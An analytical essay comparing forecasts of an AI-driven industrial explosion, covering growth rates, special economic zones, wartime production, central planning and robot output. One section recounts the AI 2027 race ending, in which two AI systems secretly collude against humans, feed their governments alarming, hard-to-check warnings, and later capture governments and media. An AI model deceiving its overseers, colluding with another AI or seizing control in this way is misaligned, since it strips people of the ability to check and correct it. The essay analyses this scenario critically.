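80,000 Hours instead describes the limit on growth as one doubling a year, whereas a fourfold increase is two doublings. The figures most likely measure different things. Robots and chips can quadruple while total output less than doubles, because land, minerals and personal services grow more slowly. On the same page, the AI population doubles "once or twice a year", which would fit either figure.

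Fourfold annual growth cannot continue for long. If a cap of 80 million robots in 2032 quadrupled every year, it would exceed a trillion in 2039, or about 160 American robots for every person on Earth. The number of robots allowed would have risen more than 16,000-fold by then, but output growing at 80% a year would have risen only 61-fold. Either the governments tighten the limit during the decade, or companies fall well short of it, or most of the later robots are small and add little to output.

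The plan's payments to citizens raise a similar question about measurement. As jobs disappear (only 8% of Americans still have one by 2036–37), the government pays everybody a dividend. Alexander says it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. The reviewer gives a different starting figure, $45,000 in 2032. Paying $1.6 million to about 340 million Americans would cost some $540 trillion a year, around 18 times the country's present GDP. On the growth path above, the whole economy would be only about 20 times its present size in 2035, so the dividend would absorb nearly all of it. That is hard to believe while most output is going into new factories.

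Part of the explanation is that the plan ties the dividend to computing power, which grows faster than the economy. The sum may reflect how much computing a citizen could buy at earlier prices. It does not imply 64 times as much housing and food within two years.

The growth figures come from a model that depends on how quickly robots can take over physical work. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a reviewer who prefers the plan to *AI 2027* wishes the team had explained its forecasts of robotics automation in more detail. He guesses that growth would be lower, at 30–60% a year, even though he expects weaker restrictions than the team wants. Weaker restrictions should mean faster growth, so his lower figure reflects doubt about how quickly the robot economy could expand.

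The team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives Kokotajlo's reason for publishing it anyway, which is that it is good to recommend what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

### If AI stalls or spreads slowly

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of scenarios instead of a single forecast, borrowing methods from organisations that plan for uncertainty. It followed the energy company Shell in considering how supply-chain bottlenecks and scarce resources can speed up or choke off a technology, which it thought relevant to AI because of hardware and electricity. It followed RAND, an American research institute, in connecting new capabilities to particular military events.

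In one of the Centre's scenarios, AI stalls or spreads slowly, whereas the other works assume that it advances and spreads quickly. AI makes engineers more productive by helping with calculations and paperwork, but people still have to design the machines, manage the sites and solve unexpected problems. Robots spread as industrial equipment usually does, when a factory owner finds that a particular machine will pay for itself. Building more robots still depends on people, so there is no reason for output to start doubling every year or two.

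Slow growth would not necessarily mean that AI had stalled, because capable AI could exist for several years before it had much effect on national statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper published by Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Over four years, that would be growth of about 7% a year. The paper places this far beyond conventional estimates, such as an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, and compares it with accounts such as *AI 2027*. But even a robot economy that triples every year adds little to national growth while it is small, so 7% growth in the late 2020s would be consistent with either the first year or two of a fast industrial explosion or a boom in software and data centres that never led to one.

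### Differences of technology and differences of purpose

| Work | Growth | Main limit | Who directs production | Military purpose | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Doubling in about a year, possibly weeks later on | Physical building and assembly | An AI planner in the zones | An arms race justifies the zones | Settlement from 2030 or satellites around the sun by 2035, depending on the ending |
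| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more, possibly several doublings | Regulation and public resistance | AI in the factories; a government project controls the AI | Central to the argument | No role |
| Amodei | 10–20% a year possible; 20% a goal for poorer countries | Experiments, data, complexity, people, physics | Markets and governments, with AI advice | Democracies keep a lead in AI and arms | No role |
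| Rudolf | About 5% around 2030, faster later | Experiments and long-term judgement | People, who delegate more each year | Rivalry in the background | Factories due to cover Mars by 2055 |
| Plan A | About 80% a year, 2033–39 | Treaty caps on robots and chips | Many companies, with permits | Caps meant to prevent an arms race | Mostly after 2040 |
| CFG, slow case | No industrial explosion | The abilities and adoption of AI | People | Not a driver of industry | No role |

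Plan A and *AI 2027* differ mostly in purpose. One team wrote both, with similar beliefs about what robots could do, first to predict a race and then to recommend a way out of it. Growth in Plan A would be faster without the treaty, because companies are already bidding $200,000 for permission to run another robot.

Aschenbrenner sees human resistance as the chief obstacle to growth, whereas abolishing every regulation would weaken only one of Amodei's five limits. Prototypes would still take time and data would still be missing. Amodei's lower growth rates therefore reflect a disagreement with Aschenbrenner about technology. Rudolf agrees with Amodei on this, although his dates for the automation of AI research are close to those in *AI 2027*. Forecasts with similar dates for that automation can still differ tenfold or more on growth a few years later.

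Each writer's purpose explains more of the last two columns. Aschenbrenner wants the American government to take charge of AI, so he concentrates on what factories could do for an army. Amodei also cares about military strength and wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, but he wrote his essay to describe AI's benefits and says little about weapons. Neither needs to discuss space, because Amodei's essay stops five to ten years after powerful AI arrives and Aschenbrenner is trying to influence decisions in the 2020s. Their silence isn't evidence that they think industry in space is impossible or distant.

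The Centre's slow case also belongs in the comparison because planners include unwelcome or undramatic futures so that officials will have thought about them, whether or not they are the most likely. Readers cannot infer from the slow case's inclusion how probable the Centre considers it, just as they cannot infer from Plan A's 80% growth what its authors expect to happen.

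## Special economic zones and the security case for waiving rules

A company that wants to double its factories every year needs a lot of land and many permits, and in most rich countries either can take more than a year to obtain. In *AI 2027*, a military emergency removes this obstacle. The US and Chinese governments fear each other enough to set aside land where the usual rules do not apply, and they let AI run what is built there. Without that permission, the robot economy would grow far more slowly, however good its engineering.

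### From a warning to a zone

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the events leading to the special economic zones begin when Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using its own AI, DeepCent-2, to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises that weapons able to withstand all of this will be ready within a few months. The generals are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop but speed up deployment anyway, and the same happens in Beijing. Both governments then create their zones, which attract displaced workers with very high salaries and a share of the equity.

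By then the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans, so both have an interest in alarming the people they advise. Their warnings would also be hard to check. The AI Futures Project lists intelligence analysis among Agent-5's military uses, so the system giving the warning would also sift the evidence for it. But the warnings become more accurate over time, because each country's zones do produce weapons and give the other country a reason to expand its own.

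The slowdown ending reaches the same point without this deceit. Safer-3, which has no secret agreement with its Chinese counterpart, tells the president he can hold back, race or make a deal. He chooses to race in an election year, when most voters want AI development to stop and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%. The scenario therefore assumes that fear of a rival outweighs public hostility, at least for the three months it takes to get the zones started.

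Military rivalry also creates demand. An economy that doubles every year must find uses for its output, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether ordinary consumers could afford it all. The reader accepted that an arms race could absorb any amount of output, because there is no limit to how expensive one can get, but considered this a special case rather than a natural extension of today's economy.

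### What a zone is for

The zones in the race ending provide exemption from rules, concentrated planning and containment, while an ordinary special economic zone mainly provides the exemption.

Exempting a zone saves time by replacing thousands of approvals with one, and repeated delays slow a fast-growing industry much more than a single delay does. Suppose a group of factories can duplicate itself in a year. With no delays, it grows 1,024-fold in a decade. If the government takes a year to approve the whole zone and requires no further approvals, it grows 512-fold. But if every new factory must sit idle for a year awaiting approval, it grows only 89-fold, because each generation of factories starts building the next a year late.

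Concentrated planning means a single authority decides what the factories make, where they go and who gets scarce parts. Waiving the building rules in a zone doesn't require this, since a government could let fifty companies compete there, each with its own AI. *AI 2027* has a single planner, presumably because one company's AI is far ahead of its domestic rivals and already advises the government.

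Confining robot factories to separate zones keeps pollution, dangerous processes and large numbers of robots away from homes. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a columnist asked Kokotajlo whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. He wasn't sure, but if humans kept AI under control, he could imagine most people living much as they do now, with robot factories filling special economic zones nearby.

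In the race ending, containment lasts for about two years, until Consensus-1 gets permission to build outside the zones. People would have resisted this earlier, but by then the AI has captured the governments and the media. Such a boundary protects people only while someone outside the zones can refuse to move it. Waiving rules also makes containment harder to enforce, because the waived rules may include the inspections that would reveal a leak or an unauthorised factory.

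### Zones that rivals can inspect

The monitored zones in Plan A serve nearly the opposite purpose to the zones in *AI 2027*, where governments lift restrictions. In a Plan A zone, a government allows an otherwise forbidden activity, subject to caps, permits and inspection by the other treaty parties.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives two main reasons for the rule. He worries that unequal growth could start an arms race, and he says technology that cures cancer could also help somebody make biological weapons or mirror life. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and natural immune systems might not work against them. He adds that the rule would keep a 200-storey nano-assembly plant out of people's backyards. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks of growth to benefit from it.

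The monitoring follows a method that the plan first applies to data centres. The two governments trace AI chips through customer records, move them to licensed sites and let each other's inspectors in. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Robots would probably be harder to trace, because only a few plants can make advanced AI chips, while thousands of firms can make motors, gearboxes and machine tools. But a hidden robot economy large enough to matter would need a lot of steel, electricity and land, and satellites could detect much of that.

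The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Negotiators would also have to agree on what a robot is. US Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs, while Republicans might want a high one to create wealth. The review suggests leaving the cap out of the main treaty and adding it a year or two later, because the cap is partly meant to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip plants if the treaty collapses, and that danger is small at first.

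The reviewer is also unsure about the geographical restriction. Negotiators could keep it even if they dropped the cap. Inspectors who could visit every robot factory would at least know how fast a rival was growing, which is much of what Alexander wants from the zones.

### Shenzhen and less famous zones

Shenzhen is the obvious evidence that a zone can transform a place. According to official figures, its economy grew by an average of 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, doubling about every 3.7 years. Its population rose from a few hundred thousand to more than 17 million. That supports the last step of the chain in *AI 2027*, in which money and workers move to wherever the rules and wages are attractive. But even Shenzhen's economy took almost four times as long to double as the scenario's self-sufficient zones would.

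Shenzhen also grew by escaping central planning. China let foreign companies invest there, let employers hire on contracts instead of through state assignment, and in 1987 auctioned the right to use a plot of land. Firms decided what to make. Shenzhen is therefore good evidence for exempting zones from rules, but it counts somewhat against concentrated planning. It also had capital, managers and customers next door in Hong Kong, and it was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

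Most zones have done less well. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries*, studied 346 zones in 22 countries. They measured economic activity by the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images, because few zones publish reliable output figures. Larger zones tended to do better, but zones in general struggled to sustain growth and move into more advanced industries.

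*Economic reforms and industrial policy in a panel of Chinese cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) compared cities that received zones at different times between 1988 and 2010. It found that a state-level zone was associated with about 20% higher city GDP. This is a large effect for a local policy, but it is a gain in the level of output, about a quarter of a doubling.

These studies mostly rule out the idea that lighter rules produce very fast growth by themselves, but they cannot show what would happen in a zone full of capable robots. In the zones that economists have measured, growth also depended on skilled workers, roads and demand, so removing a few rules made a limited difference. If machines supplied the labour and skills, permits could become one of the main remaining limits, and waiving them would make a much larger difference.

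### Wartime boards and emergency powers

Governments have planned production and suspended ordinary rules before, usually in wartime. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States Congress passed a law allowing the government to sign contracts without competitive bidding. In January 1942, the government set up the War Production Board to direct industry, and in February carmakers stopped making cars for civilians.

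At first, the Board ranked orders by priority, but the armed services gave so many orders the top rank that the ranking became meaningless. In 1943, the Board began instead to divide the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among the services, which passed parts of their shares to their contractors. Controlling these three metals let planners control most of what factories could make, so they could leave the details to private companies, which still worked for profit. This planning was much looser than having an AI choose the position of every machine.

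In 1942, the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the military had ordered more than the country could produce, and that trying to meet every target would leave factories half-finished and weapons without parts. Army officials resisted the calculation for months before the services cut their programme. An AI planner could do the same calculation in seconds but would still need military leaders to accept the result.

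World War II is strong evidence that a democracy can waive rules quickly after it is attacked, but weaker evidence that it can do so in response to a warning. In 1940 and 1941, when much of Europe was already occupied, American carmakers took military contracts but resisted giving up civilian production. The governments in *AI 2027* act on a forecast of danger, before any attack, so their situation is more like that of the United States before Pearl Harbor than after it.

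The closest precedent for the zones may be Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the United States built to enrich uranium for the atomic bomb. Starting in 1942, the army acquired about 59,000 acres and removed around 3,000 residents, some with only a few weeks' notice. By 1945 the site held a fenced city of 75,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Oak Ridge combined exemption from ordinary rules, planning and containment, and it succeeded in enriching uranium for the bomb, but the government is still cleaning up the mercury and radioactive waste.

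In peacetime, the American government's main power over industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies fill government orders before others, allocate scarce materials and finance new capacity. It does not exempt a factory from environmental law or local zoning, so the president could use it to direct suppliers to a robot zone but not to create one.

In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act more ambitiously, shutting down the advanced AI projects of five companies and having them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. According to a note, this is legally possible only because the companies' leaders cooperate and do not sue. Steel companies did sue in 1952, when President Truman seized their mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the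 Supreme Court ruled against him within two months of the seizure. Truman had not relied on the act, but the case shows that American courts can reject a claim of wartime necessity even during a war.

### Land and permits in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to relax rules for AI data centres and power supply, but not for robot factories. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to find government land that companies could lease for large AI data centres. In July, President Trump replaced this with an order to speed up federal permits for data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. A project could qualify on several grounds, including that it protected national security. The Department of Energy then named four of its sites for development, including Oak Ridge.

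The administration justifies this partly by citing competition between countries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and presents faster construction and deregulation as groundwork for American dominance. The *2025 AI Action Plan* also puts pressure on states by instructing federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and to limit that funding if the rules could make it less effective.

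AI companies have argued for similar changes. In a report, Anthropic proposed faster permits for data centres and energy projects to sustain America's lead in AI, and said that the executive branch could act without new powers from Congress. Agent-5 also argues for lighter rules on grounds of national leadership in the story, but humans wrote Anthropic's report for the public to read and dispute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has gone further and proposed "special compute zones", where government would help companies quickly build clusters of several gigawatts.

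Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire, home to the headquarters of the country's fusion research agency. The government offers data-centre developers help with planning permission and faster grid connections. The zones are meant for places that can supply a lot of power, so they direct developers to suitable land as much as they exempt them from rules.

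| Zone | Rules | Who decides what to make | Purpose of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, from 1980 | Looser on foreign investment, hiring and land | Mostly firms | To try out market reforms in one place |
| Oak Ridge, 1942–45 | Few ordinary limits | The army and its contractors | Secrecy |
| American federal sites, 2025 | Faster permits | Firms | To mark out land for lease |
| British AI Growth Zones | Faster planning and grid connections | Firms | To steer data centres towards power |
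| Race ending | Red tape waived | An AI | To separate factories from people, until 2030 |
| Plan A | Caps, permits and inspection | Many companies | To let rival countries monitor growth |

None of the real measures puts an AI in charge of production or suspends environmental law as a whole. But they show that governments will treat AI infrastructure as a special case years before there is a superintelligence to advise them.

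### Whether rules and neighbours would slow the build-out

Resistance has grown along with the construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a Washington Post newsletter, that the push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. In August, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Texas has a reputation for welcoming heavy industry, so it is hard to attribute the opposition to a few unusually strict places.

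A robot zone would probably provoke more opposition than a data centre. It would be larger, noisier and dirtier, and the robots it made would compete directly for people's jobs. It would also depend on mines and power lines outside the zone, each of which needs its own permits. Reviews of major projects under American environmental law took four and a half years on average in the 2010s. A delay that long would leave an industry able to double every year at less than a twentieth of the size it would otherwise have reached.

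The usual reply is that competition weakens such limits. If one American state refuses a factory, another can offer it land and a tax break, and countries can compete in the same way. More than 30 states already have tax incentives for data centres. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to low growth. He also thinks his estimate of roughly annual doubling would hold even under heavy regulation. If so, ordinary rules would matter much less than a refusal to allow the robot economy at all.

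There is some evidence that national governments are moving towards lighter rules. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every G20 member endorsed principles in September that discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. But the principles are non-binding, and they concern the oversight of AI more than the siting of factories. Local voters and grid operators can still block construction.

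Nuclear power shows that competition does not always force a country to relax its rules. American companies almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, partly because of regulation and local opposition, while France and later China built dozens. The United States accepted this for decades because falling behind meant only somewhat more expensive or dirtier electricity, and other fuels could fill the gap.

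Falling behind in a robot economy would do more harm, though perhaps not immediately. Suppose a rival's robot economy starts at 1% of the size of a country's whole economy and doubles every year, while the country's economy grows by 3.5% a year. The robot economy would take about seven years to reach the same size. For the first three or four years it would look like an impressive but small industry, and voters could reasonably doubt that the trend would last. Competition would probably weaken the limits eventually, but later than *AI 2027* depicts, unless leaders trusted a forecast enough to act on it early. In the scenario, leaders do so because the forecast comes from a superintelligence.

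### Whether an AI could plan without prices

Friedrich Hayek set out the best-known objection to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shipper knows which boat has spare room. Nobody can collect all this in one office in time to use it, but prices make this unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it, though few of them know about the mine.

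The arithmetic of planning is the easier part of the problem. Suppose a zone makes a million kinds of product. Planners can describe it with an input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other, expanded here to cover single products. Let *A* be the table of how much of each product goes into one unit of every other, *d* the list of goods that the planners finally want, and *x* the total amount of each product that the factories must make. Production has to cover both the final goods and everything used up in making them, so

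*x* = *Ax* + *d*.

Solving a million such equations by the standard method takes roughly 7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which a hundred H100 chips could in principle do in a few minutes. A real plan would also have to choose between production methods and schedule deliveries, which is harder, but a superintelligence is unlikely to fail for lack of computing power.

Hayek's objection is that the numbers in *A* change daily and nobody has them all in one place. *AI 2027* offers an answer of sorts in the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending. There, an AI is on the phone with every supplier and potential supplier, tracking the parts that the zones need or may need, and cameras cover the factory floor. The planner can learn what the foreman knows by talking to him while watching the machine.

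A reader commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests a limit to this answer. Markets compute a plan, but they also reveal what people want. A superintelligence could probably do the computing, and could learn for itself how much wood and work go into a chair, but it would find it much harder to learn how much a particular person would need to be paid to drive a taxi or dig a trench. People may not know this themselves, and they have reasons to exaggerate. The reader makes one large exception for a single unified system whose parts all share the same goal, since no part would gain by misleading the others.

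The zones in the race ending come close to that exception, because copies of one AI control the machines and consumers' tastes hardly matter. The planner still uses prices when it has to deal with people, paying workers high salaries and buying supplies from the ordinary economy.

This becomes harder as the zones grow. While they buy 1% of the world's copper, the planner can use the market price to judge what copper is worth to everybody else, but once they buy most of it, the price mainly reflects their own orders. The planner would then have to calculate internal prices. This is possible in principle, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed in 1939 how to derive such values from a production plan. But they would only be as accurate as the plan's data, and the economy would be getting more complicated as the planner got smarter.

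A single planner can also repeat the same mistake everywhere. It might put a faulty joint into ten million robots, whereas fifty competing companies would try several designs and find out which wore out first. A careful AI could run its own trials, but it would have to spend resources on designs it thought inferior.

The equation also doesn't specify who decides *d*, the list of things worth making. In the race ending, the AI effectively decides, and its goals differ from those of the humans it works for. A planner with such goals could be dangerous even if it overcame all of Hayek's difficulties.

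### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

If permission matters so much, the countries that grant it most easily may pull ahead. In their conversation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They consider whether such a country could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

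An authoritarian government has an advantage because it can clear land without long court cases, ignore residents who object, and direct savings into factories at the expense of consumption. It can also suppress protests by workers who lose their jobs. China, the most likely example, already has over a quarter of the world's manufacturing. In February 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that companies owned by the central government had formed a consortium for "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The consortium, which also includes private firms and universities, will work on shared datasets and on core technologies along the whole supply chain. The report is evidence that China intends to coordinate, but state media would be unlikely to report that the coordination was going badly.

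Slow approval of special economic zones could cancel out the advantage of a lead in AI. Suppose the United States develops the necessary AI a year before China but takes two years longer to approve its zones. China's robot economy then starts a year earlier. If China also starts with twice as many suitable factories, and both robot economies double every year, China's will be four times as large for as long as that growth lasts. If the approval delay were only one year, both would start at the same time, and China's would be twice as large because of its additional factories.

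Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years, which may be the reasoning behind the figure. But a larger economy does not always have better technology. China's economy was several times larger than Britain's in 1840, and Britain won the First Opium War. The comparison works better if the larger economy grew through more advanced machines, as a robot economy would.

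Authoritarian government has drawbacks too. Officials who fear their superiors tend to report what those superiors want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local leaders exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that people needed to eat, and tens of millions starved. Cameras and AI monitoring could make it harder to lie about a factory, but they would do less to make a ruler listen to bad news. A ruling party that depends on controlling everything might also hesitate to let an AI run its industry.

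Democracies can also move fast once they agree that they are in danger, as the United States did in 1942. The authoritarian advantage depends on how long that agreement takes. It could take weeks after a visible attack, but years if the danger appears only in a rival's growth figures. If the rival doubled every year, each year of delay would halve the democracy's relative position.

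## Converting existing factories and directing human workers

After a government sets aside land and waives the rules, people do the physical work of building the first robots because there are too few capable robots to do it. AI designs the machines and manages the sites. Output can still grow very fast for a while, because companies can convert factories that now make something else. Growth from conversion ends when companies run out of suitable factories, and by then robots need to be doing most of the building.

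### A tenth of the car plants

*AI 2027* bases its industrial forecast on US car production, which it puts at about a million a month (roughly right if pickup trucks count as cars). Anyone who bought and converted a tenth of the car plants might therefore make 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, OpenBrain can pay for the plants with a fraction of 1% of its shares, and the owners are keen to partner with it. But the forecast for mid-2028, only about four months after conversion begins, is a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not explain the tenfold rise.

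Part of the explanation may be that most robots are much smaller than cars. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, compared the two by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If a robot weighs 80 kg and converted plants process half as much material as before, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years. The same method, applied to a tenth of American car production, gives

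100,000 cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 940,000 robots a month,

which is very close to the million in the scenario.

Weight is a crude measure, though. In a LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, *how quickly could robots scale up*, one reader objected that a humanoid has far more parts per kilogram than a car, so it needs more machine time. Todd agreed that he should have allowed for this, perhaps by halving his figure. In response to a similar doubt, Kokotajlo said that cars and robots use the same basic components, such as batteries, chips, sensors and electric motors, and that robots don't need the giant casting presses used for some car bodies. But an electric car has one or two large motors and a humanoid has dozens of small ones, so a plant that makes car motors would need new machinery to make robot motors. A converted car plant provides a building, a power connection, a trained workforce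 and some general-purpose equipment, but most of the specialised parts would have to come from elsewhere.

### Five times faster than the Second World War

*AI 2027* relies on the precedent of the Second World War, when car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks. It assumes that converting factories to make robots would go about five times faster, because a million superintelligences would organise it. It describes this estimate as a reasonable guess that is very uncertain.

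Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan is a useful check on the forecasts. Ford joined the programme to build the B-24 Liberator in early 1941, at first only to supply parts, and in October it received permission to assemble whole aircraft. The first finished bomber left the plant in September 1942. Production peaked at 428 bombers in April 1944, and by the end of the war Ford had built 6,972, plus parts for 1,893 more.

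Willow Run took about 19 months to produce its first bomber and about 38 to reach peak production. At five times that speed, OpenBrain would take nearly four months to build its first robots and about seven and a half to reach full production. If it began in February 2028, it would reach these points in June and around the end of September. In the scenario, the zones are running in May and production is due to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, which is somewhat faster than five times Willow Run's speed.

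The comparison is a little unfair to the scenario, since Ford built Willow Run on farmland, while a converted car plant already has walls and a roof. A robot is also more like a car than a bomber is. But Ford could get parts from almost 1,000 of its own factories and outside suppliers, and it was copying an aircraft that another company had already designed and flown.

Some of Ford's delays seem like the kind AI could shorten. A congressional committee complained in 1943 that Ford had modelled its production line too closely on a car plant, against the advice of people who knew aircraft. Changes requested by bomber crews took so long to reach the line that separate centres had to modify finished aircraft. Bombers of the first version were generally obsolete by the time they were complete, and most went to training units. An AI that could simulate the line and teach each worker individually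 might avoid much of this.

Other delays came mostly from the difficulty of keeping and housing workers rather than from planning. Willow Run was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit at a time of petrol and tyre rationing, and in one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100. The first government dormitory did not open until February 1943, five months after the plant completed its first bomber. The very high pay in the zones would help with recruitment, but workers would still need housing.

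The scenario's pace would also be exceptional compared with national wartime production. American military aircraft production rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944, a little over 30-fold, or about one doubling a year. Growth was faster in the early years. On LessWrong, in *how quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo guessed that combat aircraft production rose tenfold in one or two years and then doubled annually. He suggested that a wartime effort without superintelligence might raise humanoid production from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years, a tenfold increase every year. Todd pointed out that wartime industry had not quite grown that fast.

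Kokotajlo guessed that, with superintelligence in charge, annual production would reach a billion humanoids within about a year. That is more than 80 times the annual rate in the published *AI 2027* scenario. Todd thought another fivefold speed-up from superintelligence was plausible.

### What Colossus adds

A note in *AI 2027* cites a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the normal time. The data centre was Colossus, which Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. In the scenario, superintelligences are as far above Musk in the relevant skills as he is above an ordinary construction manager. *AI 2027* takes Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

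Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's praise of xAI warrants caution because Nvidia sold xAI the chips. The usually cited figures for xAI's Colossus data center are 122 days to build the site and 19 days from the arrival of the first racks to the start of training. xAI saved time by bringing in gas turbines for power and moving into a disused appliance factory, so the project resembles a factory conversion in that respect.

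However, xAI was installing equipment that other companies already made in quantity. A robot plant also needs new parts from suppliers who may have to build new production lines. And a single project can finish early partly by getting scarce equipment ahead of other customers, but not every factory in a country can do that at once. Colossus is decent evidence that good management can cut construction times severalfold, but weaker evidence of how quickly a whole supply chain could change products.

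Conversion times at modern car plants suggest a smaller requirement than the fivefold figure. A full assembly retool in the United States can take six to ten months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. The scenario's zones are running about three months after conversion starts, so the work on the buildings and assembly lines would have to go only two or three times as fast as it does now. Raising output tenfold as soon as the lines were ready would be harder.

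### People following instructions from AI

AI could also get more out of the existing workforce. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under step-by-step instruction from AI. Workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches and advises each of them in real time. It also uses the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories. In *AI 2027*, workers get their instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

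Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round to 10.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. One study of mostly manual jobs found a standard deviation of about 20% of average output. Assuming a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much as the average worker. Another study gives 1.9. The estimate for organisations uses only two standard deviations above average, because AI cannot quickly replace a firm's old machinery. This gives a range of 1.7 to 3.7.

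One critic objected that the calculation assumes a normal distribution. If productivity has a fat tail, meaning that a few people are many times better than average, then bringing everyone up to the level of the best would far more than double output. Davidson and Hadshar's own notes mention a study that measured productivity in dollars and found that a worker three standard deviations above average was 25 times as productive as the median. A defender of the estimate replied that most studies find roughly normal distributions, except in elite knowledge work. The critic answered that researchers mostly measure tasks in which nobody can be vastly better than anyone else.

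Even if the critic is right about the distribution, AI could pass on only some of what makes the best workers better. It can tell a novice electrician what an expert would do next, but it cannot give him steadier hands. On an assembly line, where everyone works at the same pace, one exceptional worker adds little. Workers probably differ most in jobs that depend on judgement, and AI is already making most of the judgements at this stage. A factor of two therefore seems reasonable for ordinary factory and building work, though it could be much higher in skilled trades.

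The other two factors look more doubtful. Firms are often productive partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the gain for firms by the gain for workers counts some of the same improvement twice. Doubling the manual workforce is possible only where at least half of all workers have other jobs. In a country where 70% of people already do physical work, moving everyone else into it would increase the manual workforce by only 43%. Some former office workers would also prefer living on a basic income to doing manual work. If organisations improved twofold and the workforce grew by a quarter, with the gain for individual workers unchanged, output would rise fivefold instead of tenfold, assuming there were enough machines and materials.

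Either gain would happen only once. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so if it took two years, output would double about every seven months and then level off. After full automation, the robot economy's growth rate would depend on how fast machines can reproduce themselves, so the earlier boom would not be evidence that output could keep doubling at that rate.

### Robot production in 2025

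Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

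The growth in humanoids is the least reliable of these trends. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The growth in quadrupeds is a better guide, since companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers now sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

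Industrial customers want more reliability than general-purpose humanoids have shown. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many expect machines to work 99.99% of the time because stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. That allows less than an hour of failure a year. The American manufacturer Agility has reached this standard in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work. Humanoids must also meet the existing safety rules for industrial machinery, and standards specific to them are still in development.

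### Targets and deliveries in 2026

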